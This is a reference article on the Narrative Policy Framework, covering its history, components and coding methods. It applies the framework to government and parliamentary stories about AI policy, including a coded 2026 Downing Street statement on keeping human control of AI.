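# The Narrative Policy Framework and the stories told about AI strategy and AI risk

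## What is the Narrative Policy Framework?

The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) is a method for studying how stories shape public policy. Researchers break a speech, a government strategy or a newspaper article into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. With enough texts, they can count these parts, compare the two sides of a dispute, and test whether some stories work better than others. The American political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named the framework in 2010 and have since developed it with Elizabeth Shanahan. Their early cases were mostly environmental, such as wildlife in Yellowstone, wind farms off Cape Cod and climate change. Other researchers have since applied the method to artificial intelligence.

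*The Narrative Policy Framework*, by Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, centers on whether narratives play an important role in the policy process. This is hard to test, though many politicians take the answer for granted. A lobby that tells a vivid story and then wins may have won because of its money, or because the public already agreed with it. Researchers who use the framework run experiments in which people read different stories about the same policy and then report their opinions. These can isolate the effect of a story, but only far from any real decision. Researchers also compare what rival groups publish with which group gets its way, which keeps them close to real decisions but cannot easily separate the effect of the story from that of money.

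### A quarrel over what counts as science

Many policy scholars studied stories before 2010. Most of them were post-positivists, who held that people always encounter political facts through language and social meaning, so a researcher's job is to interpret the particular case. Positivists wanted defined concepts, causal claims and predictions that evidence could refute. In 1999 the political scientist Paul Sabatier published *Theories of the Policy Process*, a collection that left out the post-positivists. Critics protested, and Sabatier answered in 2000 that he had no interest in popularising an approach that was not "clear enough to be wrong", meaning clear enough that one knows what would count against it. The claim "the more readers like a story's hero, the more they support its policy" meets that standard, while "stories matter in politics" is too vague to test.

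*The Science of Stories* (Jones, Shanahan and McBeth 2014) describes how this quarrel reached Idaho State University, where McBeth taught. His early work on the Yellowstone bison was postmodern in spirit, and when he and his colleagues submitted work of this kind to public policy journals, hostile reviewers faulted the methods. Jones and Shanahan, then graduate students, went back to documents from two interest groups in the region and helped write a codebook so that others could repeat and check the reading. The resulting paper came out in 2005 after three difficult reviews. One anonymous reviewer had advised the team to look up Sabatier's exchange with his critics, and five years later Jones and McBeth used Sabatier's phrase in the title "A Narrative Policy Framework: Clear Enough to Be Wrong?"

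Jones and McBeth thought narrative could be studied scientifically. According to 山邊's Japanese summary in *先端課題研究19文献レビュー（社会政策・社会福祉②）*, their paper opens with the American fight over health-care reform in the summer of 2009, when opponents talked of "death panels" and supporters collected personal stories from citizens. Jones and McBeth then pointed to researchers who had already studied stories by ordinary scientific means. In a 1992 experiment on the risks of radon gas, for example, information in story form held readers' attention better than other forms did. Such studies contradicted the claim that scientific standards cannot apply to narrative. Jones and McBeth offered the framework as an addition to interpretive work and insisted that it did not threaten that work.

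### The parts of a policy story

Suppose a newspaper column calls for compulsory testing of AI systems in hospitals. The column is invented, but it has all four parts.

The setting is the story's context, such as laws, geography, evidence and economic conditions. Readers mostly take it for granted, though sometimes the dispute is about the setting itself. In the column, the setting is a country where no law requires a hospital to test a diagnostic system before buying it.

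The three basic characters are villains, who cause a harm, victims, who suffer it, and heroes, who promise to end it. Some studies add beneficiaries, who gain from a policy. The column's villains are companies that sell untested systems, its victims are misdiagnosed patients, and its hero is the health regulator. Characters can also be non-human. Researchers have coded bison and "the environment" as characters, so a writer could make the AI system itself the villain.

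The plot links the characters to each other and to the setting over time. Many studies borrow their plots from the political scientist Deborah Stone. In her "story of decline," things were once good, then got worse, and are now intolerable. The column follows this plot: careful doctors once checked every scan, cheap software pushed them aside, and now the mistakes are piling up.

The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy solution or a call to action. Here, the moral is that parliament should require tests before sale.

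By the framework's minimum definition, a policy narrative has at least one character and some reference to a public policy, so a text does not need all four elements to count. The single sentence "Regulators must protect patients from untested AI" meets this definition, while "diagnostic systems misread four per cent of scans" does not, because nobody in it acts or suffers. Shanahan and her co-authors accept that other scholars use different definitions and ask only that researchers state which one they use. Claisse and Delvenne object that what policy analysts call narrative has little in common with what is examined in narratology, the academic study of storytelling. They say, in a deliberate provocation, that "there is no narrative in a policy narrative". They have a point about texts that only just meet the minimum, since one character and a policy do not make a sequence of events. Researchers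 can reduce the problem by reporting narrativity, the number of story elements that a text contains.

### Five assumptions

In *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022) set out five assumptions that underlie the rest of the framework and acknowledge that researchers seldom test them.

The framework's first assumption is social construction. A real world exists whether or not anyone perceives it, but the meaning people give it is what matters for policy. A data centre uses the same amount of electricity no matter who looks at it, but one campaigner may see it as a sign of national strength and another as a strain on the power grid.

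The framework's next assumption, bounded relativity, is that meanings differ from person to person, but only within limits, because people interpret the world through identities, ideologies and other settled habits of mind. The framework's answer to its critics depends largely on this assumption.

Another of the framework's assumptions is that policy narratives share a general structure. Settings, characters and the other parts recur in every field of policy, so it makes sense to sort them, count them and analyze them statistically across cases. The framework differs most sharply here from the post-positivists, who consider both form and content unique to each case.

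The three-level assumption is that stories work on individuals, among groups, and in whole cultures and institutions at the same time. Shanahan and her co-authors adopt it as a practical way to decide what a given study is about.

The last assumption is called *homo narrans*, Latin for the human being as storyteller. It holds that narrative is the main means by which people process information, communicate and reason. It rests on ten postulates from psychology and political science. People decide with little time and information. They rely on mental shortcuts, and they feel before they think, by some 100 to 250 milliseconds in the research cited. They seek out sources that agree with them, argue against evidence that does not, protect their sense of who they are, and take cues from the groups they trust. The tenth postulate is that everyone's preferred shortcut is the story. This needs its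 own evidence because it does not follow from the other nine; a person can defend an identity just as well with a slogan or a statistic. The framework's model of the individual is meant to be refined through experiments.

### Three levels, three kinds of evidence

The choice of level settles what a researcher collects and how. The table condenses the guidance that Shanahan and her co-authors give.

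| Level | What the researcher studies | Typical data | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | How stories affect individuals | Survey answers, interview transcripts, observed behaviour | Experiments, surveys, interviews, focus groups |
| Meso | How groups and coalitions use stories | Written texts, speeches, videos, social media posts | Content analysis, network analysis, statistics |
| Macro | How cultures and institutions carry stories | Archives, original artefacts, secondary sources | Historical analysis, process tracing, counterfactual analysis |

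A micro-level study of AI policy might give one group a story with a heroic regulator and another group a plain list of facts, then ask both about a proposed law. Meso-level studies usually use content analysis, which means reading many texts with a fixed set of codes. Researchers also look at this level for strategies such as the devil-angel shift, a measure of whether narrators mostly cast their opponents as villains or themselves as heroes.

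Macro-level stories are the ones that hardly anybody disputes. Shanahan and her co-authors give "progress is good" as an example. Groups that accept this story still disagree about how to achieve progress, with some saying that the market should dictate it and others that government must regulate to secure it. People could argue over licences for AI developers without anyone questioning whether progress is good. To study a macro-level story, a researcher would have to trace decisions step by step through old records (process tracing) or ask which rival stories never developed (counterfactual analysis).

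Few researchers have studied the macro level. Schlaufer, Kuenzler and colleagues reviewed the research published up to mid-2021 and found 124 empirical studies. Of these, 94 worked at the meso level alone, 26 worked at the micro level alone, and one included the macro level. One reason is that people rarely spell out what everybody assumes, so researchers have little text to code. Another is that the framework has never included a close definition of the macro level. It has hypotheses for individuals and groups, but for cultures it points to theories from elsewhere. The reviewers call for further research to conceptualise the macro level and see room for new methods there. They also note that most meso-level studies describe the stories that groups tell and take their effect on policy for granted. This is a large gap, because the framework's central question is whether stories affect policy.

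### Does counting lose the meaning?

Interpretive scholars object more fundamentally that a story's meaning arises between a teller and a listener on a particular occasion, and that no two occasions are alike. In their view, a researcher who counts heroes and villains across a thousand documents records the parts of the stories but misses their meaning.

van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse, framing and narrative*, show what is at stake with a few pages of transcript from the British inquiry into the Iraq war. Roderic Lyne, a member of the inquiry, questions the former prime minister Tony Blair, and both men tell a story in which Saddam Hussein is the threat. A tally of villains would find them in agreement. But Lyne mentions September 11 only to divide his questions into before and after. Blair picks up the date and makes it the moment when the whole "calculus of risk" changed,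 so that acting differently afterwards looks reasonable. A good codebook might record the change of setting. It would hardly record that Blair took the date from his questioner and turned it to his own use. For van Hulst and his co-authors a story's effect depends heavily on performance of this kind, and they do not regard the NPF as an interpretive approach at all.

The framework's developers call this problem narrative relativity and do not claim to have removed it. They argue that meaning varies in patterns. Belief systems produce some of these patterns. Given the same neutrally worded story about Covid-19 vaccines in late 2020, American conservatives would tend to view the vaccines badly and liberals would tend to view them well. Strategies produce other patterns, since narrators in quite different disputes assign blame, or widen and narrow a conflict, in recognisable ways. A researcher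 who knows the belief systems and the strategies can generalise about content as well as form.

The reply seems good enough for questions about large groups. A researcher who wants to learn whether two camps respond differently to a story can treat the peculiarities of each reading as noise. But Jones and colleagues also argue that anyone who thinks each telling is unique must think the variation is random, which does not follow. An interpretivist can accept every pattern and still hold that the particulars decided the outcome on a given occasion.

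The reply also depends on researchers already understanding the belief system in question. Kuenzler, Stauffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework*, examined 189 studies and found that researchers use characters consistently, but that plot and belief systems remain underused or unclear. Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative power in the narrative policy framework*, doubt that beliefs are a reliable measure of power where belief systems are still shifting, as in newly formed policy fields. AI policy is a young field, so this doubt applies to it. They also concede, more broadly, that the framework lacks a clear account of power. Interpretive scholars ask who gets to tell a story and who stays silent, which researchers cannot learn by counting published texts.

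Counts are decent evidence of what groups choose to say, but poor evidence of what a particular story meant to the people who heard it. Researchers using the framework can add interviews or close reading to fill this gap. Jones and Radaelli (2015), in *The narrative policy framework*, judge the framework largely compatible with interpretive work, despite major differences over how researchers come to know anything. In practice, researchers seldom combine the two. Kuenzler and colleagues report that most studies still lean toward positivism.

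### Where researchers have tried it

The assumption of general structure implies that the framework should work anywhere, but the evidence for this is thin because most of the research comes from the United States. That country was the subject of 74 of the 106 single-country studies in Schlaufer and Kuenzler's review, and about a third of all the empirical studies concerned the environment. The limited evidence from elsewhere is encouraging about narrative structure. In a comparison of English and Hindi news coverage, every narrative element appeared in both languages, although the types of character and the proposed solutions differed.

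It is much less certain that stories matter in the same way outside liberal democracies, and the reviewers call for more tests there. Their database included only one study set in an electoral autocracy, Russia. They also discuss a second Russian study, on debates over urban policy, which found the framework useful for examining how government and opposition communicate. However, that study argues that limits on free expression narrow the range of stories, and that critical stories have limited influence on decisions under authoritarian rule. Anyone who uses the framework to code AI strategies from China or Russia is therefore applying it where it has barely been tested.

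Research on AI policy also uses two related approaches, framing analysis and the study of sociotechnical imaginaries. Framing analysis examines which aspects of an issue a text selects and emphasises. *Bounded Stories* (Shanahan, Raile and colleagues, 2018) treats a frame as a boundary within which several different stories can unfold, whereas the NPF examines who does what to whom within the story. Sociotechnical imaginaries are shared visions of a desirable future reached through technology, which need not include a villain or a victim.

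## How is a text about AI coded?

Coding a text means giving it labels from a fixed list, such as "villain: AI companies" or "moral: compulsory testing". Much of the work comes before the labelling, when researchers choose which texts to read, decide how much text each set of labels should cover, and write down what a coder must see before calling somebody a villain.

### Texts, units and the codebook

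Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty (2022) fully documented these decisions in *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift*, a study of American cities that limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. They searched the Boston Globe and the New York Times from 2010 to 2017, noted which organisations the articles mentioned, and then searched those organisations' websites for "sanctuary city", which produced 559 documents. They kept the 282 that contained a policy narrative, used the word "sanctuary" and fell within the dates, and randomly selected 164 of them to code.

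An AI study could copy this procedure with a phrase like "frontier AI", but it would also draw on too few sources. All the narratives against sanctuary cities came from one think tank, the Center for Immigration Studies, so the findings about "opponents" describe only that think tank. Newspapers similarly keep quoting the same few AI companies and campaign groups.

The unit of analysis is the piece of text that receives one set of codes. Smith-Walter and his co-authors used the whole document. Smaller units suit simpler questions. In one codebook reproduced in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), coders decide whether a single sentence mainly concerns economic policy, social policy or neither. Sentences work less well for stories, because the hero and the villain often appear several paragraphs apart.

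The codebook defines each code. Researchers usually take some codes from theory and add others after reading a sample of the texts. Wolton, Crow and Heikkila (2022), in *Stepping Forward*, expect narrators to praise heroes, blame villains and invite sympathy for victims. They also code allies, opponents and "charismatic experts", whom narrators cite to make their evidence look credible. A research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG, 2026) describes a newer type, the "loser", who has no direct part in the original problem but suffers from the solution. A start-up that cannot afford compulsory AI tests would be one. Each added type captures a real distinction but also makes it easier for two coders to disagree.

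### A Downing Street statement, coded

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The table shows a coding of the account published that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This coding is an illustration made for this reference, and no second coder has checked it.

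| Element | Coding | What a second coder might prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | AI models are advancing much faster than expected; Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 | Add the recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) |
| Heroes | The British government, nations acting together, the AI Security Institute, independent experts | Code the experts as allies |
| Villains | "Bad actors"; whoever attacked the DWP | Add AI itself, or the companies that make it |
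| Victims | The public; the DWP | Code the public as beneficiaries of better health care and jobs |
| Plot | AI nears a tipping point, and governments must act while humans still have control | Stone's story of decline |
| Moral | Nations should agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Add the British cyber security bill as a second moral |

The compact would have four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute, a government body, would offer to evaluate companies' models.

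The statement contains two stories, so it seems better to treat each story, rather than the whole document, as the unit of analysis. In the first story, AI systems begin to build their successors without human direction, and the remedy is an international agreement. In the second, attackers probably used AI tools against a government department, and the remedy is a domestic law with tougher fines. Using one set of labels for the whole document would mix a story in which AI acts with one in which people use it.

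The plot is the hardest element to code. The story of decline fits badly because the danger Burnham describes is mostly in the future. Deborah Stone also describes a "story of control", in which people discover that they can control something they had thought they couldn't. That fits a little better, but in Burnham's account humans have control now and might lose it. Coders would need a written rule for such cases.

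Belief systems are also hard to code. Shanahan and colleagues require researchers to ground their measures of belief in a theory, such as cultural theory, which sorts outlooks by how far people accept outside control and how closely they feel tied to a group. Burnham's insistence that elected governments must shape AI's future looks "hierarchical" in that scheme, but his appeal for nations to come together could be read as "egalitarian". In their review, Kuenzler and colleagues also found that plot and belief systems were the elements that gave researchers trouble.

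### Can an AI system be a villain?

Even characters are hard to code when one of them is a machine. Smith-Walter and his co-authors require only that a villain cause or threaten harm, so it needs neither a mind nor a motive. Their coders accepted legislation as a hero and the US Constitution as a victim. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) used a language model to code speeches about Covid-19 by Angela Merkel, Boris Johnson and Scott Morrison, and the villain was consistently the pandemic. If a pandemic can be coded as a villain, so can an AI system that "can improve itself without human direction".

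The objection to labelling such a system as the villain is that a company has to build it before it can do anything, so the label may excuse its makers. But the Downing Street statement hardly blames the makers. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, offered them the institute's help, and questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their concerns. A coder who accepted the objection would be left with "bad actors" and some unidentified attackers as villains, and would miss the danger that takes up most of the statement.

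The best solution is probably to use two codes, one for who or what does the harm and one for whom the narrator holds responsible. A story about runaway machines and a story about reckless companies can describe the same accident but suggest different laws, and a single villain code may fail to distinguish them.

### How far do two coders agree?

To test a codebook, two people code the same texts independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of decisions on which they match, but this can overstate reliability when a code is rare. In the sanctuary study, coders agreed on 491 of 492 decisions about whether veterans appeared as characters, or 99.8 per cent. But veterans hardly ever appeared, so two coders who always answered "no" would have agreed about as often.

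Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For veterans, alpha was only 0.666. That is the value one gets if one coder found veterans once and the other found them twice. For the policy solution, where the coders disagreed 33 times, alpha was 0.923, because both coders used those codes often and usually matched. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.8 and allows only tentative conclusions down to about 0.667.

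Villains seem to be harder to code than victims. When four people coded climate news for Otmakhova and Frermann, their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. The study also supports coding a story's parts separately. Annotators agreed 37 per cent of the time when they chose directly among 16 descriptions of familiar climate stories, and 63 per cent of the time when the researchers worked out the story from separately coded parts.

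### Three narrative strategies

With reliable codes, researchers can compare how narrators arrange their stories to influence policy. Shanahan and her co-authors name three strategies.

Scope of conflict refers to attempts to draw more people into a dispute or keep them out. In the framework's usual hypothesis, narrators who think they are losing try to widen the dispute by claiming that the burdens fall on many people and the benefits go to few. A campaigner against a data centre might say that every household's electricity bill will rise so that one company can profit. Narrators who think they are winning say that few people are burdened and many benefit.

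Causal mechanisms explain how the harm came about, and so who deserves blame. The framework uses four, taken from Stone. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops people's welfare payments. In an intentional story, officials wanted to cut those people off. In an inadvertent story, they wanted faster decisions and did not foresee the errors. In an accidental story, a power failure corrupted the records. In a mechanical story, the system applied a rule that somebody had built into it, and nobody decided the individual cases. The most persuasive mechanism varies from case to case. Smith-Walter and his co-authors cite a study of bison policy in which stories of intentional harm were more persuasive than mechanical ones, and an experiment on campaign finance in which the mechanical version won more support for reform.

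The devil-angel shift compares heroes with villains:

devil-angel shift = (H − V) ÷ (H + V)

In one common version, H is the number of times narrators present their own side as the hero, and V is the number of times they present their opponents as villains. In an invented example, an AI industry association that presents itself as the hero six times and its opponents as villains twice scores (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = +0.5, an angel shift. In another, a campaign group that presents itself as the hero once and its opponents as villains five times scores (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67, a devil shift.

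Researchers have used different formulas. A misprint in a 2013 article left out heroes other than the narrator. Tanya Heikkila and her co-authors cleared this up with Shanahan in 2014, but several later studies still used the narrower count, and some divided by the total number of characters, including victims. Smith-Walter and his co-authors count every hero and villain, whichever side they belong to.

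These choices change the Downing Street statement's score considerably. Counting each character once, the table's four heroes and two villains give +0.33. Adding self-improving AI as a villain lowers the score to +0.14, and adding the AI companies as well lowers it to zero. If only political opponents can be villains, the statement has none and scores +1. Readers therefore learn very little from a score without the formula and the list of characters.

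### What the scores leave out

The shift is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how many heroes or villains a text contains. A text with no villains scores +1 whether it has one hero or forty. The shift also ignores severity, since a careless regulator and a malicious one each count as one villain. Nor does it measure exaggeration, although Paul Sabatier and his colleagues described the devil shift in 1987 as the tendency to see opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. A campaigner who correctly calls five companies negligent gets the same score as one who makes the same accusation falsely.

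The score may not even track whether a side is winning or losing, which is what researchers first used it to explain. An early study found that the winning side leaned towards the angel shift and the losing side towards the devil shift. Later work on fracking in four New York counties did not support this finding. In the sanctuary study, neither side's shift changed significantly after Donald Trump's order against sanctuary cities in January 2017, although the order was a clear victory for opponents of sanctuary. The lasting difference was between the two sides, with opponents averaging −0.50 and supporters −0.08.

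Victims do not enter the formula at all, so Smith-Walter and his co-authors proposed a solidarity shift:

solidarity shift = (VI − (H + V)) ÷ (VI + H + V)

VI is the number of victims. If the invented campaign group, with its one hero and five villains, also mentions six victims, it scores 0. If the industry association mentions no victims, it scores −1. In the sanctuary study, supporters' texts averaged 4.63 victims and opponents' texts 2.44. Yet the chapter reports a higher solidarity shift for the opponents, which is hard to reconcile with its formula and counts, so the raw counts are safer to rely on.

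Narrativity is simpler to calculate. If a text gets one point each for setting, characters, plot and moral, the Downing Street statement scores four. "Regulators must protect patients from untested AI" scores perhaps two, for its characters and its moral. Some researchers may prefer to count heroes, villains and victims separately, so they should publish their list of elements with the score. A high score means only that the elements are present, so a dull story can also score high.

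None of these numbers measures power. In their 2025 article in the Policy Studies Journal, Shanahan and colleagues suggest looking for power to achieve something, power with others, and power over others. Burnham's call for nations to unite appeals to power with others. He mostly makes requests of the AI companies, which suggests that his government has limited power over them, yet the coding records the government only as a hero.

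The article also recommends comparisons with cases where the power in question is absent, for example through experiments. An earlier proposal was to collect stories from disadvantaged people outside the policy debate and compare them with stories from the elite. Shanahan and her co-authors see a problem with this, because someone powerful may have kept those people out of the debate. The Downing Street statement presents the public as people to protect and reassure, and no member of the public speaks in it.

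### Automated coding

Most studies cover no more than a few hundred texts because researchers read them by hand. Wolton and her colleagues used partly automated methods to code 5,708 local and state news articles about fracking. They replaced the codebook with dictionaries, lists of words and phrases that a program searches for. They cleaned the articles, built and refined the dictionaries, removed articles that contained no policy narrative, and ran the final coding. They then analyzed the articles one frame at a time, using the tone of the words around each actor to assign it a role.

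Separating by frame deals with an old obstacle to automation: the same actor can be a hero in one story and a villain in the next. The Environmental Protection Agency might rescue a river in an environmental story and destroy jobs in an economic one. Characters and solutions did differ significantly between frames. A dictionary for AI policy would face the same problem with OpenAI, or with the word "AI".

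Language models can read the context directly. *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022) was an early attempt to extract the three roles this way, without training data. The first comparisons with human coding gave poor results. In *What's the Story?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Modi (2024) used language models to code texts with the framework itself. The models gave fairly repeatable answers and did better with fewer categories, but fell well short of manual coding.

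Otmakhova and Frermann tested six models on climate news, asking each to choose the hero, villain and victim from ten groups. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The best scores were 0.36 for heroes, 0.53 for villains and 0.47 for victims. The models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now, but the mistakes are still instructive. The two weakest models kept choosing stock characters, with environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, though these seldom had those roles in the articles.

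Results outside the framework are better. Liu and Sun (2025), in *From Voices to Validity*, found that GPT-4 matched human coding of education policy texts 78 per cent of the time on detailed themes and 96 per cent on broad ones. In *Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives* (2025), models with an expert codebook reached an average F1 of 0.80 on a different narrative scheme, though the test covered only eight narratives. The figures cannot be ranked because the texts, codes and measures all differ, and percentage agreement has the weakness already described.

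Kuenzler and her co-authors welcome computational methods but warn against losing theoretical coherence and sensitivity to context. For AI policy, the obvious precaution is to have two people code a sample by hand and then compare the model's coding with theirs separately for each code. A model that identifies every moral but misidentifies the villains could still have a good average score.

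## What stories do governments and parliaments tell about AI?

By the early 2020s dozens of governments had published AI strategies, more text than a small team can easily code by hand. Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence*, examined the AI policies of 33 countries in an early application of the NPF to AI. According to the abstract, they used structural topic modelling to find recurring themes and then qualitative narrative analysis to turn these into stories. They found six common narratives, whose prominence varied over time and between countries. On the project's web page, *Analysing AI-policy narratives*, they explain that they preferred to have a program process all the documents rather than cut the material down to what people could manage.

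### From word groups to stories

A topic model relies on the fact that some words tend to turn up in the same documents. "University" often appears with "skills" and "training", and "privacy" with "data" and "consent". Researchers usually choose how many topics the program should look for. The program then estimates how common each word is within each topic, and how much of each document belongs to each topic. The two are linked by a simple sum:

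expected share of a word in a document = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the document × word's share of the topic)

Suppose a strategy is 60 per cent education and 40 per cent privacy. If "skills" makes up 5 per cent of the words in the education topic and 1 per cent in the privacy topic, its predicted share of the strategy is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034, or 3.4 per cent. The program adjusts its estimates until they fit the real word counts as well as possible. The model is called "structural" because the topic shares can also depend on features of the document, such as its year or country. Researchers can then ask whether a theme became more common after 2018, or whether European governments use it more than Asian ones.

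A topic model groups related terms, but somebody still has to go back to the documents and work out who acts, who suffers and what the text recommends. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, one group of terms includes "federal sites", "data centers" and "frontier data center", and is labelled "Federal infrastructure at government sites, including data-center buildout". The label describes the subject fairly but leaves open who builds the data centres and what happens if nobody does. Standard topic models also ignore word order, so they treat "The government protects workers from AI" and "AI protects workers from the government" as identical, although the hero of one is the villain of the other. The six narratives are therefore partly Guenduez and Mettler's own reading, and another team might have settled on five or eight.

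Guenduez and Mettler also describe the roles that governments want to play. One version of their abstract lists enabler, leader and regulator. Another adds user, presumably meaning a government that runs AI systems in its own offices. This affects coding, because a government that uses AI looks more like a beneficiary than a hero.

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, report another argument by Guenduez and Mettler, that governments may tell similar stories to avoid blame. If a policy fails, critics will find it harder to single out a minister who said what every other minister was saying. One of the three authors sat on committees that were drafting AI strategies, and their informal observations agree with this. But in 2018 the European Commission called on all member states to have a strategy by mid-2019,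 and governments that write the same kind of document at the same time, with the same Commission papers available, will probably produce similar texts whether or not they fear blame.

### The European Parliament before and after ChatGPT

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, when the EU negotiated and adopted the AI Act, its main law on AI. Goldmann's institute, CAIS, summarises the results in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its stories, the Parliament expressed confidence in AI's potential and in politicians' ability to govern it. The characters were mainly heroes and beneficiaries. Some stories were about particular fields, such as security and surveillance, and others about global competition. The stories barely changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

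Goldmann's conference abstract *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* uses the framework's categories, such as heroes and beneficiaries, to compare 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the German Bundestag. It reports about 1,400 hand-coded narratives, more than 30 per document, so the unit of analysis is the single story rather than the whole text. In both parliaments the most common plot was the story of control, in which AI causes problems that politicians can manage. The second most common was "stories of rising" in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag. These findings are preliminary, and with only 18 European Parliament documents over five years, the study could easily miss a modest shift after ChatGPT.

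*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares discussion of AI in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. In all four, it rose steeply after ChatGPT, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. The study used a topic model, and two coders then independently grouped the topics into themes, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). Congress stressed defence, the Parliament of Singapore stressed innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. The Swiss assembly discussed AI less than the others did, and focused mostly on regulation.

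The two results are compatible, because Suter and colleagues measured how much politicians talked about AI and under which headings, while Goldmann and Plümer looked at how the stories were built. Members of the European Parliament could talk about AI far more often and still say that good rules would keep it under control. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, but the Act adopted in 2024 does, so the story of control could evidently include these models too.

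### Governing parties and their opponents

A summary of "the Parliament's story" tends to hide disagreement among members. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, show how large that disagreement is about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 that connected AI to work. Their framing study codes whether a speaker treats AI as a threat or an opportunity for work and which remedy the speaker proposes, but it does not code characters or plots.

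A language model coded the speeches without being told the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, it reached an F1 score of 0.89 for threat and opportunity and 0.88 for remedies. These scores are far above the ones Otmakhova and Frermann got for heroes and villains with 2024 models, but the task is easier, since the model chooses among a few broad categories and doesn't have to work out who did what to whom.

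Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to work, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right called it an opportunity. (A speech could do both.) Social democrats called it a threat and an opportunity about equally often. One might have expected the radical right to take up workers' fears of automation, because workers whose jobs are exposed to it are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Of all mentions of remedies, 55.2 per cent were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8 per cent about regulating or restricting it, 20.6 per cent about training, and 2.3 per cent about compensating people who lose out.

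Governing parties also talked more about opportunity and investment, and opposition parties more about threats and regulation, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family, country and year. This is roughly what one would expect from the NPF, which holds that narrators who think they are losing stress how many people a policy burdens. But opposition parties may instead have less to lose by sounding alarmed, and the speeches can't show which explanation is right.

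The German results depend heavily on the choice of texts. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, Germany is among the countries that lean strongly towards opportunity, whereas Goldmann found that stories of decline came second in the Bundestag. Goldmann's documents go back to 2018 and cover AI in general, so both findings can be right. Neither supports a general claim about Germany's story about AI.

### What the European Commission promised

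Other researchers study official AI stories without using the NPF. *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy* (af Malmborg, 2023) combines policy research with work from organisational studies on how organisations make sense of uncertain situations. In this account, the Commission first described AI in terms of the future, then gave itself and others the authority to act, and finally tied the new policy to the EU's single market, where the Commission was already well established.

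An earlier conference paper, af Malmborg (2021), *EU's Artificial intelligence policy*, applies such a reading to five documents from 2018 to 2020, two of them by an expert group that the Commission had set up. The Commission compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and wrote that it would help doctors, farmers and weather forecasters. af Malmborg reads this as a story whose hero is AI itself. The EU appears as a "champion" of AI that benefits everyone, and the Commission's coordinated plan is the means of achieving this. af Malmborg calls this self-authorisation, because policymakers are using a policy document to tell readers that they need more policy. By 2020 the Commission was also warning that separate national initiatives could break up the single market.

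Af Malmborg disagrees with the NPF about why officials tell such stories, arguing that the framework treats stories as tools for reaching goals people already have. With a technology as uncertain as AI, officials may not know their goals and may use the story to work them out. This is plausible for 2018, when the Commission had barely begun to work on AI. But it is hard to test from published documents, because officials could write the same confident text whether they were already sure of themselves or still trying to become sure.

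Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, study the EU's approach to AI from 2019 to 2025 as a sociotechnical imaginary. They argue that it repeats the American technology industry's habit of treating technology as the answer to social problems.

### Fear and hope in national strategies

Bucher and her co-authors read 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. They looked for passages that could stir emotion and grouped them into three broader narratives. The first ascribes values to AI, such as fairness and service to human beings. The second makes AI feel familiar or national. The Czech strategy notes that a Czech writer coined the word "robot", and Germany's uses the slogan "AI made in Germany". The third combines fear and hope with a call to act. Belgium's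 strategy promises that AI will free people's time for family and creativity, and almost immediately warns that the country is falling behind.

The drafters seem to have done some of this on purpose. In interviews, one policy adviser said a strategy was meant to create "something like a political mandate for action", and complained of media "hysteria" that the government wanted to calm. Another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. These interviews are good evidence that some drafters think about emotion, but there were only three, so they are weak evidence of how many do.

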